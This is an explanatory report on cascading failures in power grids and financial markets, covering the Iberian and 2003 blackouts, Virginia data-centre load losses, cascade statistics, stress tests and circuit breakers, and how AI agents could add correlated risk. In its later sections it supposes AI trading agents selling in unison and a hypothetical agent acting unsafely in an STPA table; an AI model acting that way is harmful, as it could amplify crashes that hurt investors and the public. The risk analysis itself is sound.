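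Engineers disagree about what is to blame. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, says the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the power companies and data centres never coordinated their protection. Savalia works in the industry, but the 2024 record supports this view, since repeated dips caused most of the lasting loss, not the first dip. Sensitivity may matter more for the second wave of 2026, if high voltage caused it.

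Savalia also explains that the data centres behaved so alike because companies copied standard designs from one site to the next. Each site's settings were sensible for protecting its computers, since switching to batteries costs almost nothing and a power failure can be very expensive. Savalia calls the outcome inside the building "a clean success". A test of one data centre would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though the same switch at many sites took gigawatts of demand off the grid.

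The disturbances have been growing. Data centres disconnected about 1,500 MW of load from Dominion's network in July 2024 and again in February 2025, before the much larger loss of 2026. According to Savalia, NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW from data centres in 2025. Ride-through rules, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, are still incomplete.

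### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Spain, high voltage disconnected generators that had been absorbing reactive power. Losing them raised the voltage further, so feedback worsened the disturbance instead of helping as it had in Virginia. The resulting blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in some regions.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's findings appear in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a fuller account of the sequence:

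| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice, and operators calm them by cutting exports and connecting lines, which raises voltage |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
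| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The three groups of disconnections add up to 2,010 MW. Reports of a loss of more than 2,500 MW apparently include the earlier reductions in output. Those reductions matter because many renewable plants ran at a "fixed power factor", absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output whatever the voltage. A solar plant that generates 100 MW and absorbs 20 MVAr would absorb only 10 MVAr if it halved its output, and none if it disconnected, even if the voltage was already too high.

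Other voltage controls also fell short that day. Several conventional power stations that should have controlled the voltage reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled than on any other day in 2025. Its work was sponsored by Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in how the blame is divided. Only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand.

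The margin between normal and dangerous voltage was also small. Most of Europe limits its 400 kV lines to 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same level. Some disconnected at lower voltages. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV when the transformer there disconnected, compared with 435.4 kV at Badajoz. EPRI explains that fast changes on the 400 kV network caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV side of the transformers that connect many renewable plants. pv magazine reports that some plants had also set their protection below the legal limits. Virginia's data centres, by contrast, were not subject to a mandatory ride-through standard.

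Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, placed the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Eurasia Review's *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes* quotes him as saying that voltage had passed 440 kV after the third group of disconnections. Operators had 21 seconds after the first large disconnection, and 78 seconds after voltages began to climb, which was too little time to make enough decisions by hand. The panel's simulations indicate that more reserve equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

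The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were designed for power shortages rather than high voltage. When frequency falls, they cut off customers to bring demand back into line with generation. This also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it. UKERC adds that renewable plants could have controlled voltage, but Spain's rules did not require them to.

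The official measure of voltage problems was also too slow for this event, the first European blackout from excessive voltage. According to the final report, excerpted on the blog gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025*, voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, so no violation counted in Spain.

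In Spain, the three groups of disconnections grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, while the gap between them shrank from 19 seconds to about one second. These figures suggest that each loss made the next more likely, but they don't cleanly measure a propagation ratio. Voltage was also rising for other reasons, such as the disconnection of rooftop solar panels, and some plants in the third group may have been responding to the same rise as those in the second. In Virginia, by contrast, the second wave was smaller than the first.

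WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that the exact order of many events can't be established, because they happened close together and not all the clocks agreed. Some owners had no fault records for their plants, so the panel could not determine why those plants disconnected. A cascade clearly took place, since the panel found that disconnections raised voltage and so caused others, but the share of each loss that came from earlier losses is unknown.

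### North America, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 took much longer to build up. It cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US and Canadian task force traced its beginning to Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local power company, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. without the operators noticing.

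Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines. Because the operators had no alarms, they did not understand how weak their grid had become, and they discounted telephone warnings from outside.

The task force concluded that the cascade became unstoppable at 4:05:57, when a heavily loaded line from the Sammis power station to the Star substation disconnected. The line's protective device disconnected it because the combination of high current and low voltage matched the device's settings, although there was no short circuit. The cascade spread across the region within minutes. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line disconnected would have prevented the wider blackout.

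In 2003, the software failure kept the operators from using the hour they had, though it did not disconnect any of the lines. A slow cascade is easier to stop than a fast one only if someone can see it, and the operators saw nothing on their screens that gave them reason to act. In Spain, the operators had alarms and working screens but far too little time to respond.

Overloads can still spread in this way. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a broken wire that took a 400 kV line out of service. Operators plan a grid to survive the loss of any one such component. A couple of minutes later, however, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly. The plan did not cover both events together, and the remaining lines became increasingly overloaded.

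### From protective devices to AI agents

The Virginia data centres are a physical example of monoculture. Companies had copied the same designs, so a brief fault on one line set off the same response at many sites. If the operators of many batteries or buildings used the same AI model to control them, one misleading measurement could have a similar effect. NERC's investigators could find the rule that counts dips, and an engineer can work out exactly when it will act. An AI model, however, has no list of settings to inspect, and a fault might appear only with an unusual combination of measurements. But a model could adapt its response to the circumstances, which a dip counter cannot do.

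Speed is also a factor when AI controls a grid, but it isn't always harmful. The Spanish cascade unfolded faster than people could respond, and the panel recommended automatic control of reactors because manual switching was too slow. An AI controller might have connected them in time, but so might a much simpler automatic switch. Fast responses are dangerous when they add to the original disturbance, such as by disconnecting a plant that was holding voltage down. If they reduce the disturbance instead, they can stop a cascade before people have understood it.

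None of these controllers had a full view of the system. A data centre's equipment measured only the voltage at its own connection, and Spanish grid operators could not observe most rooftop solar panels. AI agents could share far more information, which might help them coordinate. In 2003, however, the operators' central control room failed because its information was out of date. An AI agent with the same data would have had the same problem unless it checked whether the alarms were working.

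The largest difference between protective devices and the investors in Danielsson and Uthemann's model is that the devices do not anticipate one another. A solar plant disconnects because its measured voltage has passed a limit, whereas the investors sell because they expect others to sell first. An AI agent that manages a data centre's power might learn to disconnect from the grid at the first sign of a disturbance, and a common update could change the behaviour of many agents at once. The records of 2003, 2024, 2025 and 2026 can't show how likely this is, because the devices in them followed fixed rules.

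There is little evidence of AI acting directly on a transmission grid, and no investigator has attributed any of these disturbances to it. NERC's draft definition of a "computational load site", which Wharton reproduces, includes buildings used for training and running AI. It treats AI as a user of electricity, not a controller of the grid. RTE, the French grid operator, has organised competitions in which reinforcement-learning programs operate a simulated grid, where a mistake cannot cut off real customers.

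The closest case in regular use is the software that automatically submits bids for Australian batteries, though not all of it uses AI. This software influences when batteries charge and discharge, but it works through the market operator's dispatch and does not open or close lines.

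## How engineers and supervisors estimate cascade risk

Engineers and financial supervisors have to judge in advance how often to expect disturbances, which even a detailed reconstruction of a past one may not show. Where they have long records, they fit statistical models to those records. Elsewhere they simulate the loss of a component, work out how a controller could do harm, or ask firms how they would act in a crisis. Most of this work concerns systems in which AI agents have played little or no part.

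### The sizes of past blackouts

Large blackouts are rarer than small ones, but less so than one might expect. In many records, the probability that a blackout exceeds a large size x follows a power law:

P(size > x) = C × x^(−α)

If α = 1, blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as common, so those between 1,000 and 10,000 megawatts cause as much total loss as those between 100 and 1,000. If α = 0.7, blackouts ten times as large are about a fifth as common, and those in the higher range cause about twice as much total loss as those in the lower range.

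*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found a tail of this kind in 15 years of North American data. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* put α at 1 for the power lost. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects exponents from other countries that correspond to an α of about 0.6 in New Zealand, 0.7 in Norway and 0.8 in China. But *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) concluded that a power law did not describe all of the European data, and that the records were too short to show that the grid was at a critical point.

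A heavy tail makes averages unreliable. *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) found that, in the western North American grid, large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones and the average blackout size varies greatly from year to year. Several years without a large blackout are therefore weak evidence that a grid is safe.

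The problem is worse for costs. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied the local networks of five American utilities and found that costs at four of them followed a power law with an α of 1 or less. Such a power law has an infinite mean, so the average cost tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. At one utility, the costliest tenth of events started at $2.40 per customer, and the worst event cost $3,523. Ahmad and Dobson then capped the possible cost at that of a month-long total blackout, which makes the mean finite. Even so, these four utilities would need at least a hundred times as many events to estimate the mean as precisely as the paper's alternative measure. Since the shortest record covers six years, collecting that many events would take centuries.

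The proposed measure is the average logarithm of the cost. Three blackouts that cost $10, $100 and $10,000 per customer have an ordinary average of $3,370, while the average of their logarithms corresponds to $215. If the worst one had cost $100,000, the ordinary average would rise to $33,370, but the logarithmic one only to $464. Because a single extreme blackout changes it less, the logarithmic average helps a utility see whether its network is improving, but it is less useful to an insurer, who has to pay the full cost.

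Ahmad and Dobson add that measures that average over the worst events can't be applied to such data. One of these measures is expected shortfall, which Nagaraj and Lee use for harm by AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee's illustration avoids the problem because every common shock in it is the same size. If real shocks varied as much as blackout costs do, nobody could estimate expected shortfall from a few years of incidents.

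The sizes of blackouts also do not show what causes them. Carreras and colleagues suggested in 2004 that the grid keeps itself close to a critical point, which is called self-organised criticality. In this view, growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts operators to add more. A model sandpile, in which added grains set off avalanches of all sizes, produced statistics of the same form. But *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that the waiting times between blackouts do not follow the exponential pattern that such models predict.

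*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation for the power law in blackout sizes, which is that city populations also follow one, and a blackout that cuts off a large city affects many people. The estimates of α were 1.37 for the populations of American cities and 1.31 for the number of customers affected by blackouts, with overlapping margins of error. If this explanation is right, limiting the spread of failures would reduce the number of large blackouts but would not change the shape of the tail. Weather can also produce a heavy tail, since a severe storm can break hundreds of local lines without any of them overloading another. A supervisor who found a power law in losses from AI agents therefore could not conclude from that alone that the agents had triggered one another's actions.

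### How far one line outage spreads

Records of individual outages give more direct evidence of spreading. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) uses 10,942 automatic disconnections of power lines that one large North American utility logged over 14 years. It groups the outages into cascades using only their times. An outage that starts more than an hour after the previous one begins a new cascade. Within a cascade, outages no more than a minute apart form one generation, and a longer gap starts the next.

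This produced 6,687 cascades, of which 84% ended after their first generation. Of the 10,942 outages, about 7,900 belonged to a first generation and 3,100 to later ones, so the propagation ratio (later-generation outages divided by all outages) was 0.28. In a branching process with that ratio, the chance that one generation leads to another levels off at about 28%, and roughly one cascade in 100,000 would reach ten generations.

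The real grid does not behave like this. With the same data, Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* *data*, found that a cascade becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. The number of generations G closely follows

P(G = k) = k^(−s) / ζ(s)

where s is about 3 and ζ(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With s = 3, the chance of a further generation is 17% after the first, 38% after the second and 52% after the third. About one cascade in 200 reaches ten generations.

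A cascade's chance of continuing rises in later generations, possibly because earlier outages weaken the grid. It could also rise because some cascades are more dangerous from the start, and those are more likely to reach later generations. Storms are an obvious possible source of that extra danger. In Dobson's fit, the chance of ten or more generations is 3.7% during storms and 0.4% otherwise. But storms can't be the whole explanation, because the chance of continuing also rises in the data without them.

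Dobson and colleagues classified cascades by the causes that the utility's staff had recorded, and found a ratio of 0.55 for cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 for the rest. The difference probably exaggerates the effect of weather, because a single weather-related outage put a whole cascade in the first group, and longer cascades were more likely to include one.

A more serious problem is that the method relies on timing alone, so it can mistake outages caused by the same storm for a cascade. Suppose lightning disconnects lines independently at an average rate of two an hour. The chance that another outage follows within an hour is then 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, so the method would record a long cascade even though no outage caused another. The researchers think this error is small over the whole record, with independent outages making up 4 to 6% of the total, but they acknowledge that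 it may be large in bad weather. AI agents that all react to the same news within a minute would also look like a cascade.

*Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) found in outage records that over half the time, the next outage was on a line that did not touch the previous one. Engineers who monitored only the neighbours of a failed line would therefore have missed most of the spread.

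Large cascades are rare, so a precise estimate of their probability requires data on many cascades. Dobson calculates that 1,000 cascades would determine the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5, and writes that this utility would need 1.3 years to collect them. That figure seems to be based on the utility's 782 outages a year, but it had only 478 cascades a year, so collecting 1,000 would take about two years. The method is still practical for a power grid, where small failures happen every day, but not for AI agents that have so far caused few or no recorded incidents.

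### How close markets are to a ratio of 1

Markets produce far more events than grids do. Researchers model the times of price changes with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In 2012, Filimonov and Sornette fitted this model to the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash, and estimated a propagation ratio of about 0.3 in 1998 and more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. By this estimate, most price changes had become responses to earlier ones, and the ratio had moved much closer to the critical value of 1.

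Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disputed this in 2013. They found that the ratio in the same contract stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, so automation had not raised it, although prices had come to respond to one another faster. The two groups disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about how long an event's influence lasts. Filimonov and Sornette used short stretches of data and assumed that the influence faded quickly, whereas Hardiman and colleagues allowed it to fade slowly over days.

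Long memory has its own danger, as Filimonov and Sornette showed in their later work on apparent criticality. They simulated events that arrived independently but at a rate that sometimes changed, and their fitted model gave a ratio near 1 when the true value was zero. A rough formula shows how this happens. In a Hawkes process with a constant background, the number of events in a long period satisfies

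variance / mean = 1 / (1 − r)²

Suppose news causes an average of 100 price changes an hour in half of all hours and 300 in the other half, and no price change causes another. The overall mean is 200. The variance is 200 from chance plus 100² from the changing rate, or 10,200. This is 51 times the mean, so the formula gives r = 0.86 for a market with no feedback.

Using short stretches of data reduces this error, because the rate has less time to change, but it also cuts off slow responses. The estimates therefore do not establish how close the market is to a ratio of 1. They also do not measure the risk of a crash, because the model counts price changes regardless of their size or direction. A price that moves back and forth by the smallest possible step can have a ratio near 1. If Hardiman and colleagues are right that the ratio was near 1 for 13 years, it was also near 1 on thousands of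 uneventful days.

### Surviving the loss of one component

Grid operators have to decide how much power to send down a line before statistics are available, so they use a rule known as N-1, which requires a grid with N components to keep running within its limits after losing any one of them. The operator's software removes each line, transformer and generator in turn from a model of the grid and recalculates the flows. If one loss would overload another line, the operator changes the dispatch in advance.

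The rule requires an accurate model but no history of failures. It also seems to work well for what it covers, since most outages in the 14-year record led to no others. It is hard to extend to several lines failing together because there are so many combinations. That utility's 614 lines form 188,191 pairs and over 38 million groups of three. Software can check many pairs, but running the grid to survive the loss of any pair would require a lot of expensive spare capacity.

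Engineers usually accept this limit because two components rarely fail together by chance. Dobson and colleagues tested that assumption and found that 8.4% of initial events involved two lines, when at most 0.2% would have if lines failed independently. In 55% of these pairs the two lines shared a substation, compared with 2% of pairs drawn at random. One likely reason is that some substations are wired so that a single fault disconnects two lines. Engineers can add such pairs to their list once they know about them.

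Shared settings are harder to list. When a line failed in Virginia in July 2026, the other lines carried the load, as an N-1 study would have predicted. But the grid lost 3,800 megawatts of demand because data centres over a wide area had similar controls. To foresee this, an analyst would have needed to know the control settings inside the data centres.

A financial supervisor could apply the same idea to AI by treating a model provider as the component and asking whether a market could keep working without it. This would be a useful test for an outage, when many firms' agents stop at once. It would reveal little about a faulty update that left the agents running and made them all sell, because predicting what a component will do when it malfunctions requires a different method from simply removing it from a model of the market.

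### Finding unsafe actions in advance

Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to look for ways an accident could happen even if every part works as designed. They first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions, called hazards, could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask how it could be unsafe, and then what could lead the controller to give an unsafe instruction.

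Take a trading agent that has to sell a large holding for a pension fund. The loss to prevent is a crash in the price, and the hazard is selling faster than willing buyers arrive. The agent controls its orders and receives prices, trading volumes and confirmations of completed trades. STPA considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the trading agent |
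|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The agent leaves its old sell orders in place when buyers withdraw |
| It acts when it should not | It sends a new order when hardly any bids remain |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sells on the strength of prices that are two seconds old |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps selling after it has sold the whole holding |

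The analysts then look for reasons the agent might act in these ways. It might send an order into an empty market because it treats high trading volume as a sign of many buyers, as the selling program of 2010 did. The remedy is to require the agent to check the remaining bids before each order. Knight Capital's faulty server fits the last row. It kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete because its stop counter no longer worked. These matches are easier to see in hindsight, but the table shows where an analyst would have looked.

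STPA needs a description of the system rather than a record of past accidents, so a firm can use it before switching an agent on. It doesn't estimate whether a crash is likely once a year or once a century. The analysis is also only as complete as the diagram of the system. A firm can diagram its own agent's control loop, but it doesn't know how its competitors' agents work, and those agents would turn its sale into a cascade. If the agent is a language model, the reason for an unsafe action is also harder to find, because no one can look inside the model and see what it treats as a sign of many buyers. Engineers can still put the required check of the bids in ordinary software outside the model.

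### Stress tests of a whole market

Supervisors can see more of the system than any one firm can, but they make little use of this in a normal stress test. They give a bank or fund a bad scenario and check whether it would survive, taking other firms' behaviour as given. Suppose two funds each plan to borrow £5 billion from the same bank in a crisis, and the bank is willing to lend £6 billion in total. Each fund passes the test on its own, but together they are £4 billion short and will have to sell assets.

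In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, the Bank of England looked for conflicts between firms' planned responses to market stress. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses described what they would do during ten days of severe stress. The Bank's staff worked out the combined effect of their answers and gave the firms a revised scenario. Some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make. The UK government bond market held up in the scenario, but sellers of sterling corporate bonds would have struggled to find buyers.

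Such an exercise captures feedback that no single firm could see, but only its first steps. If each round of selling causes 0.2 times as much in the next, the original shock and one round of responses make up 96% of the eventual total, but they make up only 19% if the factor is 0.9. Firms answering questionnaires over several months can't go through the dozens of rounds that fast programs might complete in a minute.

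Events in 2026 show why the pace of selling matters. According to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds sold about twice as many UK government bonds around the start of the conflict in the Middle East as pension funds and insurers had sold in the crisis of autumn 2022 before the Bank stepped in. The bonds sold in 2022 were more sensitive to interest rates, which narrows the difference, but the 2026 sales were still larger. Yet the market broke down in 2022 and kept working in 2026. The 2022 sales fell within a single week, whereas the hedge funds spread theirs over a month, and some of them were buying at the same time. A stress test that adds up planned sales but leaves out their timing would have wrongly rated 2026 as the more dangerous episode. AI agents could do a month's worth of selling in a day if they all reached the same conclusion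 at once.

A firm could run its agents through such a scenario instead of asking managers to predict their own responses. Unlike managers, the agents could repeat the test a thousand times, which would show how much their answers vary. The results would hold only for that version of the model and, because language models are sensitive to wording, only for that description of the crisis. The Bank's second system-wide exercise covers private markets, such as loans that investors do not trade on an exchange, rather than AI agents.

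The Bank studies AI separately, and its July report builds on a framework it published in April 2025. In an April 2026 letter, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By June she was warning that agents which react in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, from the Hong Kong outlet now財經, adds that the Bank was studying whether AI agents herd, together with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. Project Logos, which uses a simulated market, is part of this work. The Bank also plans to add AI scenarios to its tests of how the financial system would cope with cyberattacks and technical failures.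 It considers cyber risk the most immediate danger from advanced AI and describes some of the other channels as more speculative.

### How much authority agents have

The danger from trading agents depends first on whether firms let them trade. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that it carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October, is the best evidence for the United Kingdom. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives its main figures. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents:

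| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, and the last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as trading or making payments. This fits a Financial Times report, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades. It also fits the Bank's July finding that trading firms used agents mainly for research, coding and surveillance.

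A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to contradict these figures. CIO Dive reports that the survey found agents at 62% of financial firms, and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That would be 58% of all the financial firms surveyed. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of autonomy. An agent that issues refunds under a fixed limit, for example, could be classed either as autonomous or as following preset rules, so the regulators' four levels are more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

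In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals and market moves even if each one did what its owner intended, and asked for safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. The Bank's November stability report adds that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups. The committee's judgement looks reasonable for late 2026, but the survey behind the adoption figures relies on what firms reported about themselves, and the regulators caution that it describes only the firms that took part.

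Adoption figures do not measure how correlated the agents' failures are. The 22% in the table represents about 23 firms. Those firms would give the same answers about their agents' authority whether the agents made mistakes independently or all ran on one model and failed on the same day.

The figures also count firms rather than money, so a large market maker has the same weight as a small adviser. Even with limited authority, agents could lead firms to make similar trades, because people at 80% of the firms make decisions with an agent's help and may usually accept suggestions from similar models. Human approval would slow a wave of such trades but would not necessarily make them more varied.

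The survey's questions about suppliers are more relevant to cascade risk. DIGIT reports that outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider highly important, up from 35% two years earlier, and that three providers account for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns about heavy reliance on a few providers. The survey's numbers measure exposure to a shared outage better than exposure to a shared mistake, because whether two firms use the same data centre doesn't determine whether they run the same model.

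A supervisor could measure correlation directly by sending the same market situations to the agents that firms use and comparing their orders. Ross and colleagues did this with seven language models, but without the instructions, data and risk limits that a firm adds. The supervisor would also need to know how much each agent controls and whether its owner has borrowed. In its July report, the Bank treats it as an open question whether regulators have the data and indicators to see collective behaviour at all.

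### From a ratio to a loss

Suppose an agent's mistake causes a direct loss of $1 million, and each dollar lost causes a further r dollars of losses elsewhere. The total is $1 million / (1 − r). The last column shows what happens if the true ratio is 0.05 lower or higher than the estimate:

| Estimated ratio | Total loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.25 million | $1.18 million to $1.33 million |
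| 0.5 | $2 million | $1.8 million to $2.2 million |
| 0.9 | $10 million | $6.7 million to $20 million |

An error of 20% in the direct loss changes the total by 20%, whatever the ratio. If an analyst knows only that the ratio lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the highest possible total is eight times the lowest, so more work on the direct loss would hardly improve the estimate.

High ratios are also harder to measure. If cascades follow a branching process, an analyst with records of 100 cascades would estimate the total at $1.25 million, give or take $0.12 million, when r is 0.2. When r is 0.9, 100 cascades would give an estimate of $10 million, give or take $6 million, and the analyst would need about 3,600 to match the 10% precision of the first estimate.

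The published ratios differ by more than such sampling errors. The estimate for the worst half hour on Hyperliquid during the crypto crash of October 2025 was 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the measure of price impact. Those ratios would turn $1 million into $1.25 million or $2.5 million. Kohli's simulated advisers had a ratio of at most 0.06, which would turn $1 million into about $1.06 million. No one has measured the ratio for AI agents in a real market.

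An average ratio can mislead even if it is exact. Suppose r is 0.2 on 99 days out of 100 and 0.95 on the other. The average ratio is about 0.21, which gives a total cost of $1.26 million per mistake. The true average over all days is $1.44 million, and a mistake on the bad day costs $20 million. Separate estimates for calm and stressed conditions, like those Dobson made for line outages with and without storms, would show this difference, but they require records from stressed days, which are the scarcest.

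## What halts, limits and technical standards do to a cascade

An exchange can stop trading for 15 minutes and investors will still own the same shares when it reopens, but grid operators can't pause the grid, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. When a power station fails, they can cut off some customers, split the grid into separate parts, or rely on the remaining equipment to stay connected.

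They have very little time. If generators suddenly supply too little power, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f₀ × D / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and D is the shortfall as a share of the generators' total capacity. H measures inertia: it is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply full output. With f₀ = 50, D = 10% and H = 4, the frequency falls by about 0.6 cycles a second every second. Unless something responds, it goes from 50 to 49 in 1.6 seconds.

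### Pausing a market

US exchanges pause trading in a single share when its price moves too fast. The rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. Nobody may trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This gives buyers time to place orders for a share whose order book has emptied, as happened to more than 300 shares and funds in May 2010.

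Limits inside a firm act before an order reaches the exchange. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to check orders against preset limits. Its first case under that rule was against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million to settle. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit was not connected to the system sending the orders. A working limit blocks a faulty program's orders and leaves everyone else free to trade. But if many firms tie their limits to recent volatility, the limits tighten together in a crash and may block buyers as well as sellers.

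Single-share halts had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a fall in China. In *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Market makers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If shares worth 20% of the basket have halted, and a market maker thinks they could reopen 10% higher or lower, the whole basket could be worth 2% more or less than the market maker estimates. That is many times the usual profit on a trade, so the market maker bids much less for the fund or stops bidding. The fund's price then drops, and trading in the fund may halt too.

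Some funds traded 30% or more below the previous day's price that morning, although the shares they held had fallen far less. Halts protected individual shares but made other securities harder to price. Missing prices also distorted the market-wide measure. At its lowest, the S&P 500 index was down 5.3%, while SPY, the fund that tracks it, was down 7.8%, partly because the index still used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened.

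That difference matters because the index controls the market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that pauses all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, and again at 13%. At 20% the market closes for the day. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and closure at 7%. The two rules had very different records:

| Day | First halt | What followed |
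|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | Early afternoon | Down 7% about six minutes after reopening, closed for the day |
| China, 7 January 2016 | About 13 minutes after the opening | Down 7% about two minutes after reopening, closed for the day |
| US, 9 March 2020 | Four minutes after the opening | Finished 7.6% down |
| US, 12 March 2020 | Five minutes after the opening | Finished 9.5% down |
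| US, 16 March 2020 | At the opening | Finished 12.0% down |
| US, 18 March 2020 | Early afternoon | Finished 5.2% down |

China's regulator withdrew its rule on the evening of 7 January, after four days of trading. The US kept its rule, and none of the four halts in March 2020 led to a second one. But on three of those days prices closed below the level that triggered the halt, so the pauses did not end the decline. They may have made it more orderly, but this is harder to measure because nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts, and the Federal Reserve was also intervening on a huge scale that month.

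A pause interrupts the feedback between falling prices and forced sales, but it doesn't reduce anyone's debt. In the fire-sale formula, the feedback factor f depends on how far each sale lowers the price. If f is 0.9 and the pause brings back enough buyers to halve each sale's effect, f drops to 0.45, and the total fall drops from 10 times the original fall to 1.8 times. If no buyers return, the same sales resume when trading reopens. In 2010, a five-second pause was long enough for the E-mini to steady, although automatic programs could use those seconds much better than people could.

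### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also speed up the fall that the halt is meant to stop. Suppose a fund plans to sell some shares over the next hour. Selling them all now would cost an extra 0.3%, while being stuck in a halt would cost 2%. If the fund thinks the chance of a halt is above 15%, it does better to sell now. Its sale lowers the price, which brings the halt closer and gives other funds the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

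Subrahmanyam showed theoretically in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier and so make prices more variable. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a stronger result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, the mere existence of a breaker lowers the share price, raises volatility and makes the price more likely to reach the trigger.

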